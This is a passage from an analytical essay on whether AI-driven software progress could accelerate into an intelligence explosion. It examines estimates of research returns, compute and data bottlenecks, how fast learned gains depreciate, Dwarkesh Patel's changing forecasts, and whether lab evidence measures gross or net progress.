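Because r determines whether progress accelerates, errors in r matter far more than a modest δ. The most direct estimates of r come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared growth in research effort with growth in efficiency in several fields. Forethought's earlier paper reports a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

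Forethought gets the takeoff model's median r of 1.2 by starting from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it five times. It doubles the figure because more efficient training also makes each AI more capable, then raises it by about 45% for improvements made after the main training run. It then cuts the figure by about a quarter because compute for experiments would stop growing, and multiplies it by 9/16 because researchers could no longer find algorithms suited to ever-larger hardware. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. The doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other steps would give an r of about 0.6, and the median takeoff would slow down instead of accelerating.

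The underlying data are poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that detailed records of software progress over time are rare. For language models, there is usually only an average growth rate, so estimates have to assume steady progress. Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

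The estimates are also hard to apply to a takeoff. The equation comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a takeoff, that number would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough AI researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though experiments take time to run.

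Some newer measurements of software progress imply a higher r, and others a lower one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, puts the annual improvement at about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r used threefold. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, switching from threefold to tenfold would by itself roughly double r.

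But part of the measured progress may come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needs less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach the same performance. In one experiment, it was 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. When companies scale up their training, they gain more from an innovation they already had, and this appears in the trend as new software progress. With hardware fixed, those gains would stop. On balance, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

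In the most recent calculation, from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They calculate that for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

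The actual figure seems to have been lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points on the index since early 2025. That works out to about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the effect per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

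Even this conclusion depends on the disputed trend. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the reported 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but AI companies don't publish what they spend on such work.

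*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that a single number can't represent research ability. If more copies could always make up for less skill, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The paper replaces the single number with a model of separate research tasks. It also notes that there is no agreed measure of how far companies have automated AI research. If A combines abilities that can't substitute for one another, single values of r and δ will be misleading.

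### Could a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers could make rapid progress on fixed hardware if careful thinking can substitute for experiments. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from how the companies changed their mix of the two as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough for the feedback to continue, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

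Their first version gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second accounted for experiments having to grow with the leading models, and it gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both results come from the same 27 observations. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used one-third as much compute as training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the elasticity by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

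A mild shortage still leaves room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, just below 1. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. After that, adding researchers wouldn't help, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

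Depreciation would matter more here, because research effort could no longer grow to outpace the losses. Suppose automation multiplies new discoveries by 30 and β is 0.25. If λ were 0.75, progress starting from today's net growth of 0.231 a month would stop after about 23 doublings, which is just under three years' worth of overall progress. Software would come close to that ceiling in about three years. If λ were 0.97, the ceiling would be 32 doublings, and software would take more than two decades to get close to it.

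## Which takeoff arguments depend on gains that last?

One argument for a fast takeoff depends heavily on lasting gains. It holds that AI agents will learn on the job, pool what they learn, and become superintelligent without new algorithms. Arguments based on automated AI research depend on lasting gains much less, because they mostly need research software to last, and it probably depreciates slowly. But much of the evidence forecasters cite for either kind of argument measures gains without deducting losses.

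### Pooling what every copy learns

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the argument about pooled learning in June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for podcast jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were mediocre at these jobs and, unlike Patel's human editors, didn't get better with practice. Once Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs in a session, a model would begin to make good suggestions, but it lost this improvement when the session ended. Summaries only partly helped. Claude Code would undo an optimization it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

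Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But if models could learn as people do, their value would jump, because copies of a model could merge their experience. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved the algorithms, which Patel called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person. For example, it could learn to understand a video channel and its audience as well as a human editor does after six months.

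In December 2025, Patel said continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, would be the main source of further progress once AI reaches human level. He expected it to arrive in stages, with competitors copying each advance. He also expected diminishing returns from deploying more copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

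The argument assumes that lessons stay in the pool and stay true. If they don't, a fixed number of agents will reach a ceiling, where new learning only replaces what they lose. How much this matters depends on how many agents share the pool. Suppose one agent has an opportunity to learn a particular lesson f times a month, N agents share what they learn, and lessons lose their value at rate δ. On average, the pool holds a valid version of the lesson for this share of the time:

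Nf / (Nf + δ)

With a persistence of 0.75 a month, δ is 0.29. If the chance to learn a lesson comes up once in ten months of work, an agent working alone will know the lesson 26% of the time, while a pool of a thousand agents will know it 99.7% of the time. If the chance comes up once in 10,000 months of work, a thousand agents will know the lesson only 26% of the time, and a pool would need a million agents to reach 99.7%.

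Diminishing returns therefore offer some protection against forgetting, because the millionth consultant may discover nothing new but can relearn something the others have lost. Suppose the number of different lessons grows with the square root of total experience, so that four times as many agents know twice as much. Lowering persistence from 0.97 to 0.75 then cuts the number of lessons the agents hold to about a third, compared with about a ninth if every month of work taught something new. This protection works only if agents notice when a lesson is out of date, and in Xu and colleagues' tests with tools that had changed without notice, experienced agents rarely checked.

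Knowledge about a single employer doesn't have this protection, because few agents ever learn it. If an AI video editor loses a quarter of its knowledge every month, it will have about three months' worth of experience after six months and little more after six years. Low persistence would therefore weaken Patel's argument more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. AI could still become expert in the common parts of every job while knowing less about a particular workplace than a long-serving employee does. Without more agents or faster learning, AI's ability would also jump and then plateau instead of growing explosively.

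### Is on-the-job learning the main limit?

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on rewritten notes support some of Patel's complaints about summaries, but that doesn't mean learning is the main limit on agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) collects several replies, including one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who agreed with much of Patel's essay but thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, agents at the time couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or acted unwisely. Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

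If Greenblatt is right about that order, forgetting in deployed agents would have little effect on when takeoff begins. It could still affect what happens afterward, because learning may require a lot of computation. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman systems. Greenblatt inferred that AI must either learn less from each example or use more computation on it. If it uses more, low persistence adds to the computation needed, because lost knowledge has to be replaced. A pool at its ceiling has to replace a quarter of its contents every month at a persistence of 0.75, compared with 3% at 0.97.

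Mowshowitz thought existing models could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would reorganize work around what the models could do. He also thought Patel could fix many of the podcast problems with more effort. A model could start each session with examples of Patel's past rewrites, and a comment in the code could explain why an optimization was there. Developers could also train adapters or periodically fine-tune the whole model. Mowshowitz pointed out that companies spend years training people but had put very little comparable work into preparing an AI for one job.

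Each of these fixes stores knowledge that can lose its value. Past rewrites are raw records, and raw records held up well in the puzzle experiments, but Patel's taste might change. Repeated fine-tuning risks interference. If the gains faded quickly, Mowshowitz's approach could still work, but it would require regular maintenance instead of a one-time investment, and some jobs would no longer be worth automating this way.

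Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected superhuman AI programmers to speed up research so much that an advance seemingly due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. In the scenario, companies start with a crude version, fine-tuning their models on recent work every week and eventually every day. If each weekly update preserved 98% of earlier knowledge, only 35% would remain after a year. Keeping 90% for a year would require each update to preserve 99.8%. Forgetting could therefore delay the crude version, but Kokotajlo's main argument would still hold, since faster research could also produce better ways to prevent forgetting.

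### Can AI research outrun its data?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to a related objection, that AI needs too many examples to learn every job quickly. It argues that automated researchers could first use software tasks inside a data center to find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then apply that algorithm elsewhere. For example, the algorithm behind the game-playing program AlphaZero could learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go.

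Forethought expects two data problems to slow the research itself. One is that AI will have to create better training examples for itself once it is better than human experts. Companies now improve training data largely by drawing on those experts, for example by paying former bankers to build financial models. Improving the data without them is harder, but it is still possible because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

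Forethought calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and the models may be worse at research on the new design than they were on the old one. A few papers about it won't be enough, since current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well.

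This tax is a kind of depreciation, because knowledge of transformers would still be accurate but much less useful. Forethought argues that it would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months without the tax, and the tax makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each would still be a quarter shorter than the last. The takeoff model gave the same result when losses always canceled a fixed share of progress.

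The conclusion would change if the tax kept growing. If the second advance took twice as long as it would without the tax, and the third 2.67 times as long, each of the three would take 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought expects the tax to shrink as AI gets better at learning from few examples. This is plausible because AI companies would have strong reason to work on that problem, but there is no direct evidence of how large the tax would be. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

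After the explosion, AI would still have to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each job could record their work for four months, producing about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share this data with competitors, but they could make deals in which an AI trained on their data works only for them. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

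Low persistence would matter more at this stage than during the research. The recordings show how people did a job during those four months, so someone would have to replace the parts that went out of date. Exclusive deals would also split the common pool into smaller ones, which lose rare lessons more easily. Neither problem would stop an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, since employees have to keep up with the same changes. But knowledge specific to one company would take longer to build up and cost more to maintain.

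### How Patel's forecast changed

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

A major reason was progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could solve hardly any high-school competition problems. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel granted that AI had been better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but argued that AI research mostly needs problem solving. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes models better or cheaper, even if nobody can explain why. Trying a vast number of ways to combine known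 ideas could therefore be very productive.

This forecast rests on automated research, so it doesn't depend on agents in offices and shops pooling their experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel still argued that models' missing learning abilities make them less productive. He also called it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. In 2025, he saw on-the-job learning as the main obstacle and expected it to drive the explosion once someone solved it, but in the new forecast automated research drives the explosion.

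Forgetting by deployed agents would therefore do little to weaken the new argument. The research agents could still lose know-how, such as notes on which experiments failed and why. Repeating those experiments would waste computing power, which could cause a real delay if computing power were already scarce.

### Which evidence is gross and which is net?

Patel supported the new forecast with figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. They measure quite different things. The table compares them with an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests:

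| Evidence | What it measures | Gross or net? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's heaviest AI users among its researchers went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day of coding agents in one summer | Use of AI | Neither, because it measures an input |
| Claude led over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Share of work | Gross |
| Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR | Pace of work | Mostly gross |
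| The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before | Ability of finished models | Closer to net |

The share of code written by AI is also a gross measure, since it includes lines that an engineer deletes a week later. The share can rise without extra progress if AI takes over work that people would otherwise have done. METR's figure is more informative because it concerns the pace of the work, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI. But finishing well-scoped tasks faster may not improve the next model by the same proportion.

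A capability index comes closer to measuring net gains because it tests the finished model. Abandoned methods don't raise the score, and the score falls if later training damages an ability. But the best score to date can never fall, so a worse model leaves it unchanged. The index also includes the effects of more computing power and larger research budgets. Like the trends behind the takeoff model, it can't show whether experience from deployment lasts.

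A net measure also doesn't show what caused a change. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

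### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has published both kinds of evidence about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but it also found that AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. The acceleration finding is closer to a net measure because it covers the whole research process. AI can take over parts of that process without improving the next model, so the automation finding is a gross measure.

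The gap between these findings could have several causes besides depreciation. The automated parts may be a small share of research. If they take up 30% of the work and AI makes them ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 37% faster. Research may also have been getting harder, so that progress would have slowed without AI. Some of the automated work may have been of little use from the start. Depreciation could have contributed too, but neither finding separates its effect from the others, so the gap can't be used to measure it.

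Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account in an interview with the *Financial Times* on November 29. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of recent models and the faster pace of releases. The term here covers AI that helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors, but not AI that runs the whole process alone.

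Both accounts can be true. AI could produce a large part of each improvement while the overall pace stays the same, if people contribute less than before or if each improvement is harder to find. The accounts also cover different periods. The report assessed Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between October 13 and November 18, while Kavukcuoglu looked back on all four. Things may have changed in those weeks, although that is a short time for a trend to show.

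The number of releases is another gross measure. The four models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they aren't four successive steps in ability. The October report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's account about the pace of progress up to Argon, because it addresses whether the whole process sped up, while Kavukcuoglu described what contributed to particular models. If self-improvement has sped up progress since then, the best models released after Argon should score above the old trend by more than their extra computing power can explain.
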